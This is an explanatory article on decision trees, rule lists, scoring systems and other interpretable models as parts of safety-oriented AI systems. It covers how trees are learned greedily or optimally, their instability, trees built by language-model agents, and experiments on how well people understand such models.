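# Decision trees and other interpretable models as components of AI systems designed for safety

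## What are decision trees and rule-based models?

A decision tree is a model that sends an input through a sequence of tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which gives the answer. Each test, or split, usually compares one feature (a measured quantity such as age or speed) with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which test comes next. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) gives the example of START, a triage tree simple enough for ambulance crews to memorise and apply in seconds.

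People write some decision trees by hand, and computer programs fit most of the others to data. This makes trees a branch of machine learning, along with closely related models called rule lists, rule sets, scoring systems and additive models. A person can follow the structure of any of these models, at least when it is small. Most prominent AI systems today use neural networks instead, and nobody can fully follow their internal calculations. Researchers have therefore proposed using readable models for certain jobs inside an AI system, such as choosing a robot's action, blocking a dangerous action or checking a language model's output.

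Fitting trees to data goes back to 1963, when Morgan and Sonquist published AID. *A Brief History of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2015) places THAID (1972) and CHAID (1980) in the same first generation of methods. CART (Classification and Regression Trees) followed in 1984, and *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (2014) credits it with reviving interest in trees. One of its new ideas was to grow a large tree and then prune it, whereas AID used a rule to decide when to stop growing the tree. Computer scientists developed their own tree methods in parallel, including Quinlan's ID3 (1986) and C4.5 (1993).

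### A tree for a warehouse robot

Suppose a small decision tree controls a warehouse robot using two numbers: d, the distance in metres to the nearest person, and v, the robot's speed in metres per second.

```
d ≤ 2?
├─ yes: stop
└─ no:  v ≤ 1.5?
        ├─ yes: proceed
        └─ no:  d ≤ 5?
                ├─ yes: slow down
                └─ no:  proceed
```

A robot at d = 4 and v = 2 fails the first test because 4 is more than 2, fails the second because 2 is more than 1.5, and passes the third, so it slows down. A robot at d = 3 and v = 1 fails the first test but passes the second, so it proceeds without using the third.

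A path is the sequence of tests from the root, where every input starts, to one leaf. Each path reads as an if-then rule, and this tree has four:

- If d ≤ 2, stop.
- If d > 2 and v ≤ 1.5, proceed.
- If d > 2 and v > 1.5 and d ≤ 5, slow down.
- If d > 2 and v > 1.5 and d > 5, proceed.

The last rule is longer than it needs to be. The condition d > 2 follows from d > 5, and the condition on speed is unnecessary because a robot more than five metres from anyone proceeds at any speed. A path accurately records the tests that the tree applied, but a smaller set of tests may be enough to guarantee the answer. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a result by Izza and colleagues that a path can test arbitrarily many features beyond those in a minimal sufficient set.

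On a plot with d along the bottom and v up the side, each leaf corresponds to one rectangle.

```
 v
 |          |             |
 |          |  slow down  |  proceed
 |   stop   |             |
1.5         +-------------+-----------
 |          |
 |          |         proceed
 |          |
 0----------2-------------5----------> d
```

When the answers are numbers, *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) writes the whole model as f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ). Here Rᵢ is a region, cᵢ is the constant answer inside it, and I equals 1 if the input x lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The regions cover the plane without overlapping, so f(x) equals the constant for the one region that contains x.

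A decision tree tiles the plane by repeated two-way cuts, so each tile can be described briefly by its path through the tree, whereas an arbitrary tiling might take pages to describe. These short descriptions are a large part of what makes a tree readable. Räz shows a drawback of trees by comparing them with linear models (weighted sums of the features). Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change at one point knows how it responds everywhere, but they can't infer anything about one leaf of a tree from another. They have to read the whole tree to know it, which is feasible only for small trees.

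### Rule lists and rule sets

A rule list holds if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the answer. The robot's tree has a leaf on one side of every split, so it is already a rule list in all but layout. A shorter list produces the same behaviour:

1. If d ≤ 2, stop.
2. Otherwise, if d ≤ 5 and v > 1.5, slow down.
3. Otherwise, proceed.

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the form and described it as a general pattern with exceptions. The early lines hold the exceptions, and the last line holds the default. In most programming languages, a comparison with a value recorded as "not a number" comes out false, so a failed distance sensor could lead this robot to its default, "proceed". A more cautious designer would rewrite the list so that the last line is "stop".

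The order of the rules in a rule list matters. If the first two lines are swapped, a robot moving at 2 metres per second, one metre from a person, slows down when it should stop. The second line is misleading when read by itself because it has the unstated condition d > 2.

A rule set has no order, so each rule has to hold by itself:

- If d ≤ 2, stop.
- If 2 < d ≤ 5 and v > 1.5, slow down.
- If d > 2 and v ≤ 1.5, proceed.
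- If d > 5, proceed.

At d = 7 and v = 1 the last two rules both apply, which does no harm because they agree. But if the set had kept "if d ≤ 5 and v > 1.5, slow down" unchanged from the list, a fast robot one metre from a person would receive both "stop" and "slow down". Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that rules in a set often overlap like this, and that the model then needs a voting scheme to settle the answer, which a tree does not. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* reports defects of this kind in models that well-known software toolkits produce.

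Many authors use the term "rule set" only for yes-or-no questions, where every rule means "yes" and an input that matches no rule gets "no". For example, a robot could have two rules for braking, one that applies when d ≤ 2 and another that applies when d ≤ 5 and v > 1.5. Overlapping rules can't conflict because they all give the same answer.

Decision trees, rule lists and rule sets can be converted into one another. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that every rule list is a one-sided tree, that listing a tree's paths turns it into a rule list, and that its leaves form a rule set. The forms differ in how concisely they can express the same decisions. Rivest proved that, for yes-or-no features, lists whose rules combine at most k conditions can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more. The robot's tree, for example, is three tests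 deep, while no line of its rule list needs more than two conditions.

### Points, curves and ensembles

A scoring system adds up a few small whole numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. It gives 4 points for an age of 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more for an index of at least 40, and it subtracts 6 for being female. A patient with more than 1 point screens positive. A woman of 65 with an index of 32 scores 0 and screens negative, but if she also had hypertension she would score 4 and screen positive. A doctor can work this out without a computer. The robot example fits this format too, with 1 point for d ≤ 5, 3 more for d ≤ 2 and 1 for v > 1.5. The output is "slow down" at 2 points and "stop" at 4 or more. Scoring systems cannot capture every pattern, because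 each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. For example, no choice of points for distance and speed could single out "near and fast, or far and slow", which a tree can do with three splits.

A generalized additive model replaces a scoring system's points with curves. Its form is g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, each f is a function of a single feature, and g is a fixed transformation that, for example, lets the sum represent a probability. For the robot, one curve might show how the risk of a collision falls with distance and another how it rises with speed. A reader can study each curve alone, because a given change in one feature shifts the sum by the same amount whatever the values of the other features. A scoring system is the special case in which each curve has only a few steps, all of whole-number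 height. Some versions of the model also include functions of two features, which a reader can inspect as heat maps.

A tree ensemble combines many trees, either by taking a vote, as in a random forest, or by adding their outputs, as in boosted trees. Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where ensembles remain the dominant choice. Each tree in an ensemble may be as easy to read as the robot's, but the answer depends on all of them. A hundred trees of the robot's shape, each with slightly different thresholds, can divide the plane of d and v into thousands of cells. To find the output for one cell, a reader has to follow all hundred trees from root to leaf and then count the votes or add the outputs.

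The number of steps is not the only difficulty. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) refits three methods that add up the contributions of many rules (RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS) on five datasets, and examines how a reviewer would trace a prediction. Two of the patterns it describes make this hard. Rules about the same features apply together with opposite signs, so no single rule gives the model's conclusion. Rules also repeat the same test at different thresholds, so their effects add up without a clear boundary. For example, in a robot's braking model, one rule might add to the case for braking at distances below 5 metres, another below 4.2 and a third below 3, while a fourth subtracts a little below 3.5. Nobody could tell from reading these rules at what distance the robot brakes, even though each one is in plain English.

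### Neural networks and post-hoc explanations

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the inputs to the next layer. For example, a unit with a weight of 0.8 on v, a weight of −0.3 on d and a constant of 0.1 would turn v = 2 and d = 4 into 0.5. Large networks have billions of weights, which training adjusts in small steps to reduce the error on examples. Anyone with access can print out every weight, but nobody assigned that 0.5 a meaning, and its effect depends on the layers after it. Räz names four things that lower a model's interpretability, and deep networks have all of them: many inputs, a large model, nonlinear responses and complex interactions between features.

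One response to this is to use an interpretable model, whose own structure a person can follow. The other is to keep the opaque model and produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour that a separate method generates after training. This account may be a sentence, a set of similar past cases, a saliency map (which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output), or a simple model that imitates the opaque one. A tree can therefore be either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation. It is the model if it chooses the robot's actions, but a post-hoc explanation if engineers train it to imitate a network that chooses them. In the second case, the robot does whatever the network outputs, even where the tree disagrees.

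Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible. They reason that an explanation that perfectly matched an opaque model would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation used alongside the model must sometimes be wrong, and users cannot easily tell when. Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race in the same way. Rudin and colleagues call this inference faulty, but add that how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear.

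Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more willing to accept opaque models. He argues that post-hoc explanations don't reduce predictive performance and are the only kind people can give of their own decisions. He also warns that developers who tune explanations to please an audience may produce plausible falsehoods, and that moving a single pixel can greatly change a saliency map. The two positions are closer than they look. An explanation can help an engineer find a fault in a network, but it doesn't limit what the network does next, and robots that operate among people usually need such a limit.

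### Three senses of transparency

"A person can follow it" is loose, and Lipton splits the idea into three properties that a model can have separately.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The robot's tree easily meets this standard. For larger trees, the answer depends on whether the person must understand the whole tree or only follow one input through it. A full tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves, far more than anyone will read, but any single input goes through only 20 tests. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

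A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as the test "d ≤ 2" does. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, however few they use. Decomposability can also make people overconfident, because a part can look meaningful and still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age and infancy.

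Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks. The robot's tree has no training procedure, since a person wrote it. For trees that a program fits to data, whether such a guarantee exists depends on the program.

These properties can conflict. A linear model keeps its algorithmic transparency at any size, but to match a deep network it often needs features so heavily processed that the model is no longer decomposable. Calling a model interpretable is not very informative without specifying in which sense. Experiments are needed to determine how well people can follow such models.

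### Where the features come from

All of this assumes that the features are meaningful. In tabular data, each column has a meaning: age, blood pressure, number of late payments. In perceptual data (images, sound and raw text), a single value means little on its own. A tree can test whether the pixel in row 212, column 340 is darker than some threshold. That test is as simple as "d ≤ 2", but a reader learns nothing from it about what is in the picture. Guidotti and colleagues define a minimal interpretable unit as the smallest piece of the data that a person can reason with. In a table it is often a single cell, while in an image it is a shape or an object, which some earlier process has to extract from the pixels. They require an interpretable model's inputs to be interpretable too, and assume that someone can always supply such inputs.

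For the warehouse robot, this assumption leaves out most of the difficulty. The robot can measure its speed more or less directly from its wheels, but d, the distance to the nearest person, is harder to measure. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest object, which may be a shelf, and telling a person from a shelf generally takes a camera and a neural network. People can read how the tree uses d, but not how the network produced it. If a worker stands 1.5 metres away and the network outputs 6, a robot moving at 2 metres per second meets none of the tree's three conditions and proceeds, and anyone who checks the tree will find every step correct.

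## How is a tree learned from data?

A person wrote the warehouse robot's tree, but a program could have fitted one to records. Suppose engineers log the distance d and speed v at 100 moments from the robot's shifts. A safety officer labels 40 of these moments "unsafe" and 60 "safe". The program must choose the splits, their order and the answer at each leaf so that the tree gives the right label for these cases and for new ones. Most software does this greedily, taking whichever split looks best at each step and never reconsidering it.

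### Greedy induction

The procedure fits in a few lines of code, as van der Linden, Vos and colleagues show in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024):

1. If all the cases have the same label, or the tree has reached its size limit, make a leaf that answers with the majority label.
2. Otherwise, score every possible split of every feature.
3. Take the split with the best score and divide the cases into two groups.
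4. Start again from step 1 with each group.

In step 2, the program has to score at most 99 splits on d. A hundred cases have at most 100 different distances, and all thresholds between two neighbouring distances divide the cases in the same way. Once the program has sorted the distances, it can score all the splits in a single pass.

The score depends on impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels in a group are. Gini impurity is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of cases with label k. It equals the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels, so it is 0 when all the labels are the same and at most 0.5 with two labels. Entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ and ranges from 0 to 1 with two labels. CART uses Gini impurity, while ID3 and C4.5 use entropy (*Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, 2020).

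Before any split, the robot's 100 cases have a Gini impurity of 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Suppose the split "d ≤ 3" puts 35 unsafe and 15 safe cases on the near side, and 5 unsafe and 45 safe cases on the far side. The near group has an impurity of 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42 and the far group 1 − 0.1² − 0.9² = 0.18. Each group holds half the cases, so the weighted impurity is 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30. The split lowers impurity by 0.18, and the program takes it if no other split lowers impurity more. Entropy also falls, from 0.97 to 0.68.

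Counting mistakes can miss useful splits. Suppose a leaf holds 60 safe and 40 unsafe cases, and a split separates off 20 of the safe ones. The original leaf answers "safe" and makes 40 mistakes. The two new leaves also make 40 mistakes between them, even though one now contains only safe cases. Gini impurity reflects this improvement, falling from 0.48 to 0.40.

If nothing stops it, the program keeps splitting until every leaf holds cases of only one class. Many leaves will then hold just one or two cases and reflect chance patterns in the sample. Pruning removes these leaves. CART starts at the bottom of the finished tree and replaces a group of splits with a leaf wherever the splits reduce error by less than a fixed penalty for each extra leaf. It chooses the penalty by testing the pruned trees on held-back cases. Growing the full tree before pruning is safer than stopping early, because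 a split that is useless by itself may make a very good split possible below it.

### Where greed fails

Give the robot two separate brakes, one on the left wheel and one on the right. With both on it stops, with neither on it rolls straight ahead, and with only one on it swerves. In a log with 25 cases of each combination, the unsafe cases are those with exactly one brake on. Splitting on the left brake gives two groups that each have 25 unsafe and 25 safe cases, so impurity stays at 0.5, and the right brake does no better. Yet a tree of depth two is always correct:

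```
left brake on?
├─ yes: right brake on?
│       ├─ yes: safe
│       └─ no:  unsafe
└─ no:  right brake on?
        ├─ yes: unsafe
        └─ no:  safe
```

This pattern is the exclusive-or of two features. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out that every split scores zero, whatever the impurity function. If the two brakes are the only features, a program that splits anyway will find the right tree. But if the log also records battery level, floor and time of day, those columns score as well as the brakes, or slightly better by chance, so the program may split on one of them first.

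More data helps little when a greedy tree has to learn exclusive-or among many irrelevant features. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Under the theorem's assumptions, with 101 features and 8 million cases, the tree's expected squared error is still at least half that of always guessing the average. A similar bound covers ensembles of greedy trees. If the features are numerical, greedy trees struggle with exclusive-or even when there are only two features. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that CART then places its first threshold at random, and that a greedy tree of depth two almost always makes mistakes. If the first threshold is forced to the midpoint, the greedy splits below it produce a tree that makes no mistakes.

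*Top-down induction of decision trees* acknowledges that real data rarely contains a pure exclusive-or, so it also studies functions in which raising a feature can only move the answer in one direction. It proves that greedy trees can be much larger than necessary for these functions too.

### Why the best tree is hard to find

An alternative is to compare whole trees, but this can require a lot of computation. With 100 yes-or-no features and a depth of five, an exhaustive search may have to solve 200⁵, or 320 billion, subproblems. Cleverer searches are faster, but probably none is fast in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. A method that was always fast could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

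Set cover is an NP-hard problem. In a warehouse version, the task is to find the fewest cameras that together see every aisle. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) describes how earlier researchers turned set cover into a learning problem. For trees, each aisle becomes a case and each camera a feature, with the value "yes" if the camera sees the aisle. A blank case has "no" for every camera, and the goal is the smallest tree that tells the blank case from the aisles. The blank case takes the "no" branch at every split. Each aisle must leave that path at a camera that sees it, so the cameras on the path together see every aisle. Conversely, any set of cameras that sees every aisle gives a correct tree that tests them one after another. The smallest tree therefore uses the smallest set of cameras.

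Koch and colleagues prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if the program can request the label of any input, as it could when fitting a tree to imitate a neural network. Their *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard even if the tree is allowed to be twice the smallest size, or any other fixed multiple of it.

These proofs concern worst cases. Small trees on moderately sized tables are often within reach, and several groups have written programs that find them.

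### Optimal sparse trees

A search for the best tree needs a definition of "best". The usual one for optimal sparse trees is the lowest value of

error + λ × number of leaves,

where error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong and λ is a charge for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, a tree with four leaves and 12% error scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, which beats a tree with eight leaves and 10% error at 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. An extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. The larger tree would win if λ were below 0.005, so whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy a simpler tree is worth.

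The fastest exact methods combine dynamic programming with branch and bound. Dynamic programming breaks a problem into smaller ones and stores their solutions. Van der Linden and colleagues give two reasons why this suits trees. First, once a split has divided the cases, the best subtree on one side does not depend on the other side. Second, the same subproblem recurs. For example, testing distance and then speed isolates the same near, slow cases as testing speed and then distance, so the program needs to find the best subtree for those cases only once.

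Branch and bound skips subproblems that cannot lead to a better tree than the best one found so far. Suppose the search has found a tree that scores 0.16 and next considers trees that start by splitting on battery level. For each of the two groups the split creates, it calculates a lower bound, a score that no subtree can go below. If the two bounds add up to 0.19, the search can discard every tree that starts with that split. The simplest bound comes from the penalty λ for each leaf. A group either remains one leaf, which scores λ plus its mistakes as a fraction of all cases, or is split into two or more leaves, which score at least 2λ. With λ = 0.01 and 100 cases, splitting a group that has a single mistake therefore cannot lower the score.

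The first exact methods could handle only a few hundred cases, while current ones can handle hundreds of thousands if the tree is shallow. Deeper trees still take a lot of computation. In *Literati*, Upadhya and Cohen (2026) ran several optimal methods on 24 datasets with a limit of one hour per run. One of the strongest, STreeD, proved its tree optimal in 99% of runs at depth three but only 38% at depth six. These trees are optimal only on the training data and, for most of these methods, only among trees that use a preselected list of thresholds.

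An optimal method that runs out of time can do worse than a greedy one. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) explains that interrupting dynamic programming typically leaves an incomplete or unbalanced tree. When Upadhya and Cohen allowed 15 minutes per run, the greedy method CART averaged 87.6% accuracy on new cases. Two optimal methods, ConTree and Branches, averaged 85.5% and 83.7%, while several other methods did better than CART.

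Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees are more accurate than greedy ones. Van der Linden and colleagues traced the disagreement mostly to whether a study limited the depth of its trees, and ran the largest comparison so far, on 109 real datasets. Optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. Even with more data, greedy trees with a depth limit stayed less accurate, while those without one matched or exceeded the optimal trees' accuracy but remained much larger. They also rejected the old worry that optimal trees are more prone to overfitting (fitting accidents of the training sample), because optimal trees overfitted less when the size of both kinds was properly tuned. The main benefit of optimal search is thus a smaller tree with similar accuracy, which matters most to people who intend to read it.

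### Searching hard only near the root

In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), Babbar, McTavish and colleagues present SPLIT, a compromise between the two approaches. They examined large collections of nearly optimal trees and found that a greedy program would usually choose the same splits near the leaves, but often different ones near the root. A poor split affects more cases the closer it is to the root, from a few near the leaves to all of them at the first split.

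For a tree of depth five, SPLIT searches all combinations of splits in the top two levels and scores each combination by completing the tree greedily. It keeps the best combination, discards the greedy lower parts, and runs an optimal search within each group of cases that the top splits create. These searches take little computation because they involve fewer cases and fewer levels. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead one split at a time. It tries each possible first split with a greedy tree below it, keeps the best, and repeats the process in each of the two resulting groups.

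SPLIT and LicketySPLIT are reportedly often more than 100 times faster than other methods, with negligible loss of accuracy. On 17,379 hourly records of bicycle hire in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, LicketySPLIT about one, and the optimal method GOSDT about 1,000. By comparison, greedy trees are reportedly 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than optimal trees on average, and up to 10 points less accurate on some datasets. SPLIT can also provably approach perfect accuracy on some data where a greedy tree barely does better than chance.

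SPLIT did much worse in an outside test. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) compared tree methods on 26 datasets, and SPLIT averaged 80.3% accuracy against 85.2% for CART. Part of the difference may arise because SPLIT, unlike CART, requires numerical features to be converted to yes-or-no form. Until someone explains the discrepancy, anyone who uses SPLIT should also fit an ordinary CART tree and compare the two.

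### Richer splits

Another way to shrink a tree is to let each split divide a feature's range into more than two intervals. Suppose the robot's motor is safe only between 10 and 60 °C. An ordinary tree needs two splits to express this, and more if a feature has several safe ranges. Upadhya and Cohen replace the threshold with a shape function, which can send any set of intervals of one feature to the left branch and the rest to the right. For each feature, their program, ShapeCART, fits a small inner tree to cut the range into intervals, then assigns each interval to a branch so as to reduce impurity. It keeps the best result across all features. In their demonstration, two such splits replace six ordinary ones.

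Each kind of split asks something different of the reader:

| Split | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | d ≤ 2 | Compare two numbers |
| Oblique (a weighted sum) | 0.8v − 0.3d > 0.4 | Calculate a sum that mixes units |
| Shape function of one feature | temperature from 10 to 60 °C | Check a list of intervals or a small chart |
| Shape function of two features | an irregular region of d and v | Find a point on a heat map |
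| Three-way | temperature low, normal or high | Follow up to 81 leaves at depth four, instead of 16 |

On the 26 datasets, ShapeCART averaged 86.3% against CART's 85.2%, and the three-way version reached 87.8%. Shape functions of two features averaged 91.4%, against 89.6% for a rival that uses weighted sums of two features, but those averages omit three datasets on which the rival ran out of memory. Halving the number of splits does not necessarily make a tree half as hard to understand, because, as Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge, shape functions can take more effort to read than thresholds. They call for experiments with human readers.

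Their later program, Literati, searches for the optimal tree with shape functions and penalizes each point where a function switches from one branch to the other. Its results suggest that better search matters more than more flexible splits. At depth four, CART averaged 82.7% accuracy on the training data. Literati reached 87.3% with ordinary thresholds alone, and allowing up to three switches per split raised this only to 87.9%. A designer who cares about readability could reasonably keep ordinary thresholds and focus on improving the search.

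### Trees built by language models

The methods described so far use only the numbers in the table. A person who builds a tree also knows what the columns mean, and language models have some of that knowledge. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent a small set of tools to print the tree, turn a branch into a leaf, list the cases that reach a given split, and replace one subtree with another. The agent could also run ordinary data-analysis code. It was built on GPT-5 and had a short description of the data and up to 20 rounds to try changes and check them against held-back cases. Each tree took at most ten minutes to build and cost at most 30 cents, and the finished tree made predictions without a language model.

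The tests used 17 datasets of at most 2,500 rows each. In the main results, the agent's trees beat carefully tuned CART trees on 16 of the 17 datasets (15 according to an appendix) and averaged about 21 leaves, compared with about 80 for CART. The gains in accuracy were mostly modest. On a dataset about fitness-club members, for instance, the AUC rose from 0.800 to 0.818. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

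Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of mostly synthetic tables, were still much more accurate. One of them, TabPFN v2, beat the agent's single tree on every dataset except one about insurance costs. On a dataset about aerofoil noise, the tree's error was nearly three times that of TabPFN v2.

The gains over CART come partly from rounds of testing and partly from new features, which the reader of the tree also has to understand. When the language model had to produce a tree in one reply, without rounds of testing, the AUC on the fitness-club data fell to 0.692. Direct edits to the tree typically made up less than a tenth of the agent's operations, while about half analysed data or built new features. A tuned CART tree that used the agent's features beat the agent's own tree on 5 of the 17 datasets. To check whether the model had simply memorised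 these public datasets, the researchers scrambled the data but kept the descriptions. The AUC fell to 0.515, which suggests that it had not.

People can also give the agent instructions in plain language. In one test on a diabetes dataset, the glucose column was removed from the training data and the agent was told only that the feature would be available later. Its tree did about as well as one built with the column. The agent was also asked for trees in which certain features could push the prediction in only one direction, and its trees followed this rule almost perfectly. Software that enforces such a rule guarantees it, but an agent's tree has to be checked, which is possible because the tree is small. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) divides the work more strictly. A language model proposes rules from its general knowledge, and a statistical procedure arranges them into a tree using a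 few labelled examples.

### Instability

A small change in the data can produce a very different tree, which is a problem for anyone who has to approve the tree. In the 100 logged cases, the split "d ≤ 3" gave a weighted impurity of 0.300. Suppose the split "v > 1.5" puts 34 unsafe and 14 safe cases on one side and 6 unsafe and 46 safe on the other, for a weighted impurity of 0.304. The program splits on distance first because that impurity is slightly lower. If the data included one more unsafe case, in which the robot was fast but far from anyone, the impurity would rise to 0.313 for distance and fall to 0.303 for speed. The program would then split on speed first and have to choose every split below it again.

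Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, show the same effect in medical data. They fitted one CART tree to half the records of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer, and another to all of them. The first tree had a depth of four and used five features, while the second had a depth of two and used two features. A doctor who had learned to trust the first tree would have had to start again with the second. *Technical Note*, a paper on the stability of learning algorithms, describes a similar reaction among factory engineers, who lost confidence when new batches of data from the same process gave radically different trees, even though the trees predicted well.

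This kind of instability doesn't always mean poor predictions. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) notes that with enough data the different trees perform equally well. Many trees are often nearly equally good for the same data, and small accidents determine which one the program returns. It is therefore risky to read a tree as a discovery about the world, since another tree with other features might have fitted just as well. If developers retrain a tree on new data after a safety team has reviewed it, the review may no longer apply.

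Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, makes predictions more stable but leaves no single tree to read. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), which covers trees that predict the time until an event such as death, finds that trees built by optimal search are generally slightly more stable than greedy ones. It also warns against pursuing stability alone, because a tree with one split may come out the same every time but be too simple to be accurate.

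Bertsimas and Digalakis instead choose a stable tree from a large collection. They fit many trees to random resamples of an early batch of data, and many more to resamples of the full data. They then measure how far each later tree is from the early ones by pairing up the two trees' paths and adding up the differences in ranges and answers. The user picks from the later trees that no other tree beats on both stability and accuracy. On the sarcoma data, the chosen tree kept the same features when the rest of the records arrived, and only one threshold moved. Across six medical datasets, picking the most stable of these trees over the most accurate one improved stability by 38% and lowered the average AUC from 0.80 to 0.76. Both trees come from Bertsimas and Digalakis's method, so the 38% does not measure the improvement over ordinary CART.

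## Can people understand these models, and what does that let them catch?

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reached 0.77. A less accurate method learned if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma than for others.

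That rule looks doubtful even to someone without medical training, and the researchers raised it with the doctors at their next meeting. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also pay attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment had lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. If they had been sent home because the model rated them low-risk, they would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low.

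The neural network had learned from the same data, so it had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to repair this, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

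Two decades later, Caruana and his co-workers fitted an additive model with some two-feature terms to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The model's graphs showed that asthma appeared to lower risk, as it had in the earlier work, and so did chest pain and chronic lung disease. The rule learner of the 1990s had missed the pattern for chest pain, and Caruana believes that the neural network had learned it. A readable model trained alongside an opaque one can therefore reveal problems that the opaque model may share, but finding none in the readable model doesn't show that the opaque model is free of them.

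Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the asthma rule, because the rule was true of those patients too. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want the rule. It was dangerous only for deciding whom to admit, and the doctors recognised this because they knew something that was not in the data. Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column, because people can find and edit an effect that is visible.

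### What experiments with readers have found

The asthma case is a single success, and it depended on someone noticing a fault. Most experiments have measured something easier, either whether people can answer questions about a model or which model they prefer.

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and rules that test weighted sums. A decision table lays out the combinations of conditions in a grid, with the answer for each. People answered more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence when they used the tables, and they voted tables the easiest format to use. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked people how understandable they found various models. They found trees more understandable than rules, but did not always prefer the smaller model.

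How easily people understand a decision tree may depend less on its size than on the question they are trying to answer. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees, varying the number of leaves, the depth and the number of branches at each split. The most important factor was how deep a reader had to go into the tree to answer the question. A large tree can therefore be easy to use for a single case, even if nobody could describe the whole tree.

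Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes (splits and leaves together) and five matching questions about a rule list. Both models imitated a random forest that predicted diabetes. The students did better with the tree, even though it was much larger (p = 0.02). One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% on the equivalent question about the tree. A tree's branches show conditions that a rule list leaves unstated. In a second test, on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, a 15-node tree had no statistically significant advantage over a rule set.

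Newer studies also measure how well people understand a model separately from how they feel about it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people on additive models in which a feature's curve can change with the values of other features. Participants answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert did better with these models than with another kind, but still answered only 65.4% of the comparison questions correctly. Participants also found the new models easier to use and felt more confident with them.

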